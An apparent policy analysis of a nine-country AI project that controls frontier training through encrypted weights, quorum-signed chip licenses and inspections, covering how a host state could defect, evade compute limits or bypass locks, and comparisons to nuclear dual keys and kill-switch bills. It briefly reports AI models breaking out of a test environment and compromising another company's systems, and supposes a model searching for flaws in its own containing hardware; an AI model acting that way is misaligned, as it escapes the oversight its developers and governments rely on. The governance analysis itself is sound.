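The founders could also limit the links between chips, so that groups too small for a frontier run can't be combined into one that is large enough. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections to do this. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with its neighbors. But startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without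 also stopping legitimate work.

### How soon it could work

The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Possible now | Ansari |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Demonstration of the network device | A small team for a few months, plus cheaper parts | Cankaya and colleagues |
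| Counting operations on the chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| Reliable checks on data-center computing | Not possible now, but possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Harack and colleagues think most of this could happen within a few years if governments took it seriously, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to find ways around the technical checks until there is substantial progress on the open problems. Some of the delay comes from unsettled priorities. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a team at Amodo that is building such tools lists the use of agreed training code and data among the claims worth verifying. The team asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim.

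The nine founders have an advantage over rival states because they belong to the same project. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can be verified today, since shared institutions tend to give their members enough information. Engineers from all nine countries could work on the run and see what the machines were doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that inspectors who work in data centers, question staff and examine hardware would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. The founders could start by relying on people and add the devices as they become available. But like the inspectors discussed earlier, these people would be better able to warn of an unapproved run than to prevent one.

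### What a veto over training runs misses

The founders can't vote on every experiment, so they would have to let those below a certain size go ahead without approval. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the main run. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched within that limit in about four and a half years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts meet regularly to revise such limits, and lower them whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing.

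Lower compute limits are harder to enforce outside the project. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speeds assumed above, a hidden site of that size would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations but only a month to perform 10²⁵.

Ansari lists four ways around a limit on training: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its first training, and giving a finished model more computing power when it answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that a developer could train the parts of a large system separately, so that each looks like a small model. It suggests asking developers what each model is for and watching for many similar runs at once.

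The founders can make fine-tuning their own model difficult by keeping its weights encrypted and approving only software that can't change them. They have much less control over what happens to its answers, because anyone who can use the model can collect thousands of them and train another model on them. The new training run may be small, but it benefits from the computing that went into the original model.

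Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and use even less clear, because much of it is running a model to produce attempts. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses the 95% of its chips under inspection to generate attempts and a hidden 5% to update the weights. The developer would have to keep sending new checkpoints back to the inspected chips, which would be slow if the founders limited the connection. The attempts also wouldn't match what the declared model should produce, so a careful check could expose the scheme.

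An approved model could also do AI research, writing and testing better training methods without starting a run large enough to need approval. To prevent this, the founders would have to control what the model works on inside the project, which is a decision about deployment.

Finally, even if the founders stop the run after the third portion, the engineers who worked on it will still know which methods and settings succeeded, and the host state can hire them for a run of its own.

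## How long the veto holds if the host state defects

The United States controls half of the data centers, and its citizens run them. If the founders refuse to decrypt the finished model or to license another week of training, and the United States goes ahead anyway, the veto lasts only as long as the quickest way to bypass it takes.

| Route | What delays it | Likely delay | Would the other founders notice? |
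|---|---|---|---|
| Use a readable copy from before the controls began | Nothing | None | Probably not |
| Break into a sealed machine that is running the model | Tamper protection, inspectors | No reliable estimate, possibly days | Only if someone they trust is watching |
| Unlock the project's chips | Operating licenses, tamper protection | Perhaps hours with a firmware flaw, months by hand | Probably, if it takes months |
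| Force five other founders to consent | The quorum | As long as they hold out | The five would know, but the other three might not |
| Train the model again on half of the project's chips | The computing required | 145 days, or 48 with better methods | Yes, unless the host can disguise the run |
| Train it again on 400,000 chips outside the project | The computing required | 72 days, or 24 with better methods | Perhaps |

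### A copy from before the controls

Encryption doesn't protect against copies of the weights that already exist. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many checkpoints. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, because someone could have read the weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces such as a chip's power use. A developer could do this to its own hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A host state that had deleted every copy therefore couldn't prove it.

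An unfinished copy is also valuable. If the host kept a readable checkpoint saved after nine of the ten portions, it could finish the run on its half of the chips in about 14 days. With a checkpoint from the halfway point, it would need 72 days.

Even if the founders seal the training machines from the start, they can veto only the use of models the project trains. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has the project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Those companies already have readable weights for their own latest models, and the founders can't lock up a model that an American company had before it joined.

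### Broken hardware and coerced key-holders

As Aarne and Petrie note, one compromised device may be enough to extract a model but not to train one, so a lock on model weights would fail much sooner than a lock on training runs.

The host can steal the weights by breaking into one sealed machine, but only if the founders have already released the key to it. The TEE.fail attack showed that breaking in can be cheap. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how long a state would need, so it would be prudent to assume it would take only days.

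Unlocking the chips by hand would be slow. If 200 technicians could each unlock ten chips a day, they would need 100 days for the host's 200,000 chips, although training could begin on the first ones sooner. Aarne and Petrie suggest having devices log when they lose power, so that an owner has to explain any gaps to inspectors, and watching the racks with tamper-resistant cameras. Either measure would make work on this scale hard to hide. But if the firmware has a flaw, the host might be able to exploit it on every chip at once.

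The host could also pressure other governments for their key shares instead of attacking the hardware. It needs five besides its own, and how long it takes to get them depends on diplomacy rather than cryptography. The other three founders might not know about the decryption because they take no part in it, so the software should show every request to all nine founders before any of them answers. Four founders could end the pressure by destroying their shares, but they would also lose the model.

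MacAskill lists several threats the other states could make, including refusing to supply chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI, and banning their citizens from working on American projects. Most of these would take months or years to hurt the United States, so they work better as deterrents than as a way to stop a training run that has already begun.

### Training the model again

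The approved run takes 72 days on 400,000 chips. The host would need about 145 days to repeat it on half of those chips, or about 48 if training methods had become three times as efficient in the meantime. The host would also avoid the breaks for votes and the slowdown from sealed machines.

The host would have an equivalent model after 145 days, plus the time it needs to unlock the chips or find others, however well the founders guard the encrypted file.

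The other states would know immediately if the host seized the data centers, because it would have to remove the foreign staff or ignore their protests. The eight others would then have between seven weeks and five months to respond. MacAskill wants a pause of a few months, which only the longer delay would provide.

### Whether the delay is shrinking

For any particular model it is, because training methods keep improving. Estimates of how fast they improve vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on research from 2024, while Barnett collects several estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and finds the widest range, but describes its own method as quite unreliable. If the host starts a year after the original run, the estimates imply these delays:

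| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to retrain on half of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 72 to 24 days |
| Barnett | 3 to 60 times | 48 to 2.4 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 | 72 days to 9 hours, median 14 days |

The shortest times cover only computing. Engineers also have to prepare data, fix faults and carry out post-training, so a run that needs nine hours of computing won't produce a usable model in nine hours.

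A yearly average may also mislead because some progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. The gains were much smaller for tiny models, perhaps only 20-fold over the decade, but the founders' model is very large, so they can't count on gains that small.

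The newest evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

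Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly cautions that, in an earlier speed-up that began around the release of reasoning models in 2024, progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

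METR measured overall progress, which also depends on how much computing goes into training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if computing grows no faster than before, efficiency must be growing perhaps two to three times as fast, because better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) If the old rate was threefold a year, doubling it gives 3², or ninefold a year, and tripling it gives 3³, or 27-fold. A year after the run, the host would need 16 days at the ninefold rate and about five at the 27-fold rate.

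If the model is brand new, the host still needs close to 145 days, because methods on the day the run ends are hardly better than those the project has just used. The acceleration does shorten the useful life of the lock. If the founders want at least 60 days of delay, the lock provides it for almost ten months after the run with threefold yearly progress, under five months with ninefold progress, and about three months with 27-fold progress.

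They can slow this somewhat if they control research as well as the main run. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% once the growth in computing for experiments is counted. In his model, progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, so reducing experimental computing to a tenth would cut progress to about 35% of its former rate, even if the researchers worked as fast as before. Tadepalli therefore favors rules that limit computing for research, and the founders' licenses could impose such limits on the project's chips.

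The founders also can't measure the delay well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is reasonable for a company, but it leaves the best information about how quickly the US could retrain a model inside American companies.

### Chips outside the scheme

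The host might not need the project's chips. Members of MacAskill's proposed project agree to stop frontier training elsewhere, but ordinary data centers would still be full of unlocked chips. If the US requisitioned a million of them, each as fast as the project's, it could repeat the run in 29 days with the same methods, or in about ten days with methods three times as efficient.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to register. Aarne and Petrie's register of older chips would start with a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by random inspections. They doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data center exists. Barnett adds that a state expecting restrictions might stockpile chips beforehand, and that governments may keep inspectors out of military sites.

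Intelligence agencies could help find what inspectors miss. Aarne and Petrie suggest looking for unexplained buildings on satellite images, investigating companies that might be fronts, and watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might have trouble recruiting many of them without anyone noticing. As Barnett notes, watching researchers becomes much less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves.

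New chips are less of a worry than existing ones. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and four of the other founders are essential to making them. The US couldn't quickly build a second, unlocked stock without suppliers in the countries whose veto it had just ignored.

### Nuclear locks and dual keys

Governments have previously relied on locks to control devices in another country's territory. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American Thor missiles from 20 stations in Britain. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This 2-of-2 rule was meant to prevent either government from using the missiles alone.

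The keys were simple switches, and the American one was protected mainly by the officer who carried it. If British troops had tried to take it from him, the lock might have delayed them by minutes. The US response would have been a bigger obstacle. There is no public evidence that either side tried to launch alone, so the arrangement worked, but it was between close allies who had no wish to break it.

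The dual key also didn't cover weapons Britain could build itself. Britain had tested its own atomic bomb in 1952. From 1957 the US supplied additional bombs, kept in American custody, for British aircraft as a stopgap until Britain had enough of its own. American consent mattered less with every bomb Britain produced. Retraining would weaken the founders' veto in much the same way, but faster.

In the 1960s the US began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons, starting with those in allied countries. The first were little more than combination locks on the arming system. Some later versions encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, and others wreck the weapon if somebody tampers with it. The early locks resemble software that checks for a signature, which the owner can edit, while the versions that use encryption resemble model weights that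 are useless without a key.

These locks were meant to hold off a thief or a rebellious unit until American forces could recover or destroy the weapon. How long they would resist tampering is secret. Nobody is publicly known to have defeated one and set off the weapon, though as far as is known, nobody has had months to try in a laboratory.

More is known about how slowly the locks spread. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey were close to war over Cyprus, the US defense secretary learned that some tactical weapons still had no coded lock. In 1981, about half of all American nuclear weapons had only mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the lock failed because the people in charge of it cared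 more about being able to launch than about preventing an unauthorized launch.

The comparison makes an AI veto look stronger than it would be, for two reasons. A thief can't duplicate a stolen warhead, and soldiers can take it back, but a single readable copy of the weights can become a thousand copies within a day. The US also designed the nuclear locks itself and put them on weapons it had built, whereas the eight smaller founders would be trying to restrain the American government with locks that American companies had largely designed.

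### When defection pays

A veto that lasts only weeks can still be useful if it makes defection a bad bet. Aarne and Petrie analyze this with a game between two rival powers. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, and once a violation comes to light, the other side abandons the agreement too and both race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C), the value of continued cooperation, which they set to 1
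- U(W), the value of winning the race, compared with cooperation
- P(doom), the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides
- P(W|D), the chance of winning for the side that defects first, if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race and a catastrophe both count as 0. The first defector can then expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), so cooperation holds when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

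Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). They base P(doom) partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 0.1 because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that countries would coordinate. With these values, cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a state would have to give itself almost three-to-one odds before defection looked worthwhile.

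The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, but raising P(doom) to 0.33 brings it back to about 0.75.

Their report also contains a mistake. It claims that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). That doesn't follow from the inequality. In the worst case the defector is certain to win, so P(W|D) is 1, and the condition becomes

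P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two bounds agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the printed rule requires a 67% risk of catastrophe, although 33% would be enough. When U(W) is 4, it requires only 25%, but the correct figure is 75%. For example, with U(W) at 4, P(doom) at 0.3 and P(W|D) at 0.9, the printed rule implies stability, but a defector could expect 2.52, compared with 1 from cooperating.

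The nine founders don't fit the model neatly, because they are so unequal. Suppose the US values the project's benefits in proportion to its share of them. It has 52% of the equity, so taking all of the benefits would be worth about 1.92 times as much to it. If P(doom) is 10%, it should defect whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 58%. It has the leading companies and half of the chips, so it might well be more confident than that about a race against eight smaller allies. If it were 90% confident, it should defect unless P(doom) was above 42%.

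A more realistic model might be even less favorable. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, and if losing has a payoff above 0, racing becomes more attractive. The founders' best response is to reduce P(W|D) by detecting a defection early and making the delay long enough for them to act.

### When the locks fail for one side only

Locks can sometimes make a defection worse for the other members. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, members prove what their chips are doing, but the chips don't prevent them from breaking the rules. If the US cheats and the others find out, they can drop the restrictions the same day, which keeps P(W|D) fairly close to 0.5. If the chips enforce the rules and the US finds a way to unlock its own, the other members' chips stay restricted, and the US builds a lead while those members look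 for their own way to unlock them.

For example, suppose the first defector has a 55% chance of winning under verification and an 85% chance after the locks fail on one side. With Aarne and Petrie's values for the other quantities, defection is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.15 in the second, so the one-sided failure makes defection worthwhile when it would not have been under verification.

The defector could also refuse to sign updates for everyone else, so that their chips shut down. In the nine-founder project, this wouldn't work if the quorum were any six founders, because six of the other eight could keep licensing their own half of the chips. If the quorum were the US plus five others, the eight couldn't do this without the US, which could run its unlocked chips while theirs stood idle. The US would probably demand this veto, but it would also make a one-sided failure most damaging.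 An emergency key that let the eight license their own chips would solve this, but it would also give them a way to defect.

Verification alone is also dangerous because, when it collapses, everybody has unlocked chips and a reason to rush into methods they had agreed to avoid. Aarne and Petrie still expect it to be the more stable kind of agreement, as long as it addresses the risks and nobody can gain a decisive advantage within hours.

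The argument is strongest for two rivals of similar strength. It is weaker for the eight smaller founders, since a country like New Zealand would gain little from the freedom to start its own race. These founders may reasonably prefer the locks to a right of retaliation they could hardly use, even though the locks hold for two months and sometimes fail on one side.

### When AI finds the flaws

Much of the protection described so far depends on human attackers being slow. AI speeds up some attacks more than others. Opening sealed boxes still takes people with tools, but an AI system can search firmware, chip designs and signature schemes for mistakes around the clock. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme took a model 60 hours. As AI improves, the danger shifts from tampering that takes months to a flaw that unlocks every chip at once, the one-sided failure that Aarne and Petrie worry about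 most.

The host could also search for such a flaw in a copy of the firmware on an ordinary computer, test what it found on one chip, and wait. Inspectors would see nothing until the host used the flaw, and by then the model's P(W|D) might already be high.

The host state would probably also have better tools. Mowshowitz quotes a comment pointing out that AI companies keep stronger models inside than they sell, and run them with far more computing power than their customers can. Most of the AI companies in this project are American. The project's own model may be the most capable at finding flaws, and the host state could use a 30-day license to have it search for a way out of the hardware that contains it.

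Flaws take much longer to repair than to find. The founders can send out new firmware in days if a quorum agrees, but a mistake in the chip itself may remain until the chips are replaced, which takes years. The defenders can search first, though, and AI should make it easier to check software and chip logic for mistakes. The founders could require every new model to spend its first licensed weeks only on attacking the project's own locks, on machines in several countries, with the results going to all nine governments.

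## How the veto power could be misused or attacked

Nobody today can switch off every AI chip in a country at once. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. One reason is backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The difficulty of cutting power is a problem in an emergency, but it also protects data centers from saboteurs. Chips that need a new license every week lose some of this protection, because anyone who can block the licenses can stop the chips.

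### Refusing consent for a price

Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four founders can stop the project's chips by withholding their signatures. They might do so because a training run looks dangerous or because they want a trade deal, and no cryptographic rule can distinguish between the two cases.

The smaller founders can hold out more cheaply than the US. At $3 per chip-hour, a stop costs about $29 million a day in idle chips. If the founders share this loss in proportion to their equity, the US loses about $15 million a day, while four of the smaller founders lose about $2.2 million combined. But those four depend on the US for much more than AI, and a host state that has made one concession may decide to defect rather than make another.

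The founders could treat licenses like expiring rules, which a smaller group can extend. Suppose a new training run needs signatures from six of the nine founders, but the weekly licenses for an approved run need only four. Stopping the run would then take six refusals, so four founders couldn't threaten to stop it to win concessions. But they couldn't stop it for safety reasons either, and the US could continue with three allies while the other five founders objected.

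Aarne and Petrie mention the argument for leaving the threat in place that a minority could use it to demand a fair share of the benefits or stricter safety measures. For the eight smaller founders, the threat may be the main bargaining power they have once the data centers are running.

One compromise is to limit how long a minority can stop the chips. A chip with a trusted clock could accept a license with four signatures if it had gone 14 days without receiving a license with six signatures. Each extortion attempt would then cost the project at most about $400 million. But a good-faith safety veto by four founders would also end after two weeks, much less than the few months that MacAskill considers valuable.

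### Stopping every chip at once

Stopping the chips is easier than running them without permission. An attacker needs the keys of six founders to run them, but can stop them by knocking four founders' signing servers offline. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which leave time to repair the connection, and emergency channels such as satellite links or couriers with storage devices.

Longer licenses slow a genuine shutdown by exactly as much as they soften an outage, since in both cases the chip simply gets no license. If a license lasts seven days and the founders renew it daily, the chips always have at least six days in reserve. The founders get six days to recover from an attack, and a defecting host gets six days to keep computing. On the host's 200,000 chips, at the speeds assumed for the training run, different reserves would allow this much work after a refusal:

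| Reserve | Operations after a refusal | Share of a 10²⁷-operation run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 21% |

A week seems tolerable if the host has to start from nothing, but it might be enough for a host with a readable checkpoint from near the end of a run.

The founders could also issue signed stop orders, which an honest owner would pass on to the chips at once. These orders help against a misbehaving AI system only if the host wants it stopped. A stop order should need a quorum too, or one stolen key could halt everything.

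Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. With ten batches, the founders would have 90 key shares to guard instead of nine. Separate keys also make it easier to cut off a single country. If one batch went to Japan and another to Germany, a coalition could renew one and let the other lapse. Buterin's shared weekly signature would prevent this. The founders could mix the batches across countries, but a thief with one key would then control some chips in every country.

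An attacker might also stop the chips through the locks, without access to any key. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results. Some tamper defenses make this harder to achieve. For example, he suggests circuits that detect a voltage attack and reset the chip's allowance. A saboteur who could disturb a data center's power supply might trigger them in thousands of chips. An enclosure that destroys its chip after a break-in carries a similar risk, but the damage would be permanent. Less sensitive detectors would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks.

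### Destroying the keys

If four founders permanently lose their key shares, nobody can decrypt the weights again, and any chip with the matching public key built into its circuits becomes useless once its allowance runs out. An enemy who couldn't steal the model could still ruin the project by causing this loss.

Petrie's remedy is to store encrypted backups in several places and to use certified hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. But each backup is another copy that an enemy could steal. For example, an enemy might have a 1% chance each year of destroying any given copy and a 1% chance of stealing it, independently of the other copies.

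| Copies of each share | Yearly chance of losing at least four shares | Yearly chance that a thief gets at least six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 3 | Practically zero | 1 in 19 million |

On these assumptions, the backups are worth having because the quorum already makes theft very unlikely. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If all nine founders buy the same type of security module, one flaw could expose every copy. They should therefore use different manufacturers, even though that means more types of device to audit.

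Backups also make it harder to refresh the shares, because refreshing protects the key only if the holders delete their old shares. With three copies each, the founders would have to replace 27 copies at each refresh, and an old copy forgotten in a vault would still be useful to a thief.

The chips' offline key, meant for replacing broken algorithms, could also be used to install a new licensing key if the old one were lost. But allowing this would let a thief with a quorum of the offline key's shares take over every chip.

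### More people with something to steal

Joint control protects keys much better than it protects information. A spy has to get into six of the nine founders' offices to decrypt the weights, but one office may be enough to learn the training methods or a data center's security plan. If a spy has a 5% chance each year of getting into any one founder's team, the chance of getting into at least one of the nine is 37%, while the chance of getting into at least six is about 1 in 870,000. Information from one team could help a rival train its own model without any of the keys.

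One remedy would be to have a small joint team review the code in a guarded building and show the officials with the keys only a hash, the compute ceiling and the test results. However, officials who know less are easier to deceive, as the Bybit theft showed.

Inspectors pose the same problem, since anyone free to look for hidden cables can also learn how the cluster works. The verification that Aarne and Petrie propose would reveal less, because the operator always knows which facts it is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. If it refused, the other founders would have to decide whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation.

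### The H20 and the Clipper chip

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

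On August 5, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that a hardware kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function because that is optional software the user controls. NVIDIA had an obvious commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the technical objection still needs an answer.

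Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted from 1993 for encrypted telephones. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies so that neither could use it alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The chip relied on a 16-bit checksum, so a user could find a false value that passed the check after about 65,000 tries. Splitting the key made no difference because the weakness was in the chip's design, and a quorum of nine founders would be no better protected against a similar design flaw.

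The founders could address suspicions like China's among themselves by publishing the design and sharing the keys, but a country outside the project would still be buying chips that foreigners could turn off. It might buy chips without locks instead, and the veto would then cover less of the world's computing power.

### Who would hold the switch

In June 2026, the US government stopped two AI models without any special hardware. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's article on the episode. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so it suspended the models for everyone. Rozenshtein argues that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal rules for using it. Access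 returned on July 1, the day after the department lifted its order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A single department cutting off every foreign user is a good example of what the eight smaller founders would want to prevent.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop their largest AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the bill in July 2026. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, such as unintended behavior that kills ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure.

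The secretary would have to consult two other officials but wouldn't need their consent. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is less than the founders would lose by leaving their chips idle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November and that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

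Critics think such a switch could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes the fears behind the bill as inspired by science fiction. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that lawmakers haven't settled who would decide, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused, so lawmakers are under pressure to act before those questions are settled.

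"Kill switch" can refer to many things, which is part of the confusion. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible interventions at levels ranging from hardware and buildings to software and networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" who can carry out a shutdown and who may not be the model's developer. Interventions at every level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network company can block one address or many.

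The right choice depends on the incident. Blocking a criminal's access to a commercial model may be enough, whereas responding to an AI agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several owners to coordinate broader measures. In CSET's account, several organizations can act, but they don't form a quorum because each can act alone at its own level.

British members of parliament proposed *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill. It would allow regulations that let a single minister, the Secretary of State, order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the power as meant for catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

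The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, explains that a block inside Britain would do little if the same systems were still available elsewhere. This is less of a problem for the nine-founder project, because Britain and three other founders could stop its chips in every member country, although they still couldn't stop a model outside the project.

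| Measure or proposal | Who can order or cause a stop |
|---|---|
| US export order of June 2026 | One department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| *Alex Sobel's amendment* | One minister |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Any one of three international bodies |
| 6-of-9 operating licenses | Any four founders together |
| Aarne and Petrie's single-signature licenses | All the signing states together |

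None of the 2026 government measures requires several authorities to agree. But requiring more signatures to run the chips reduces the number of refusals needed to stop them. A rule that prevents one government from running AI in secret can therefore make it easier for a few governments to take AI away from everyone else.

### Hospitals and power grids

Users lost access to two models for almost three weeks during the June suspension. If one project supplied the only frontier model, they would have nothing comparable to switch to.

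Stopping a research cluster delays work and costs money, but stopping a model that helps run a hospital or a power grid could hurt people within minutes. This danger makes the threat of a shutdown more useful to an extortionist and may deter an honest founder from using the veto. Aarne and Petrie's split between research and deployment chips is meant to avoid this, since the deployment chips would keep working under rules that forbid research.

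The separation leaves the chips that serve customers outside the veto. If these were half of the host's 200,000 chips, and the host found a way around the ban on using them for research, it could repeat the training run on them in about 290 days. A larger problem is that if a deployed model turned out to be dangerous, it would be running on chips the veto didn't cover.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite gap, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Tom's Hardware points out that this incident probably wouldn't trigger the new power, because it began in a test.

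The founders therefore need some control over both kinds of chip, with a gentler version for services. The Act lists useful steps short of a shutdown: slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Under the Act, the secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The founders could use weekly licenses for research and 30-day licenses for essential services, and keep an older model ready as a replacement. The older model's weights would have to stay available for longer, giving a thief more time to steal them, but they wouldn't be the project's best.

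### From one government to a coalition

Joint control does make some abuses harder for a single government. The US alone couldn't decrypt the model for its leaders' private use. It could still cut off foreign customers of its own data centers, as it did in June, but six of the other founders could license the model to run in theirs.

Six founders acting together would have most of the power that joint control took away from the US. If each license applies to one chip, they could renew the licenses for their own chips and let the other three founders' chips stop working. They could also use the model against countries that have no key, which have most of the world's people, since the nine founders have about 760 million, or roughly 9% of the world's population. Leaders could approve each other's abuses in return for approval of their own. Abuse would require six corrupt governments instead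 of one, which is a real improvement, but a much smaller one if several follow the same ally.

Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards, which protect different people:

- States could limit the scheme to genuine threats to international security and write that limit into their laws or constitutions. This depends on courts and officials, so it is weakest against a government that has stopped obeying them.
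- Only specialized AI chips would have the locks, never personal devices. People could keep using their phones and laptops, though whoever controls the data centers would still control the AI services they reach through them.
- The requirement that every approver sign new rules protects the approvers, but not countries that aren't among them.
- The baseline ruleset is the best protection for outsiders, because small workloads need nobody's permission, but it doesn't give them a frontier model.
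- The first rules could forbid certain later ones, such as rules that target a particular country. This might be the strongest safeguard, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can express it precisely enough for a chip to check.

One proposed safeguard is to choose controls that leave less room for favoritism. If chips work only near an approved server, the server's owner can decide where chips run, but not which chips in the same building run. Requiring a license for each chip gives the issuer much more power over individual users.

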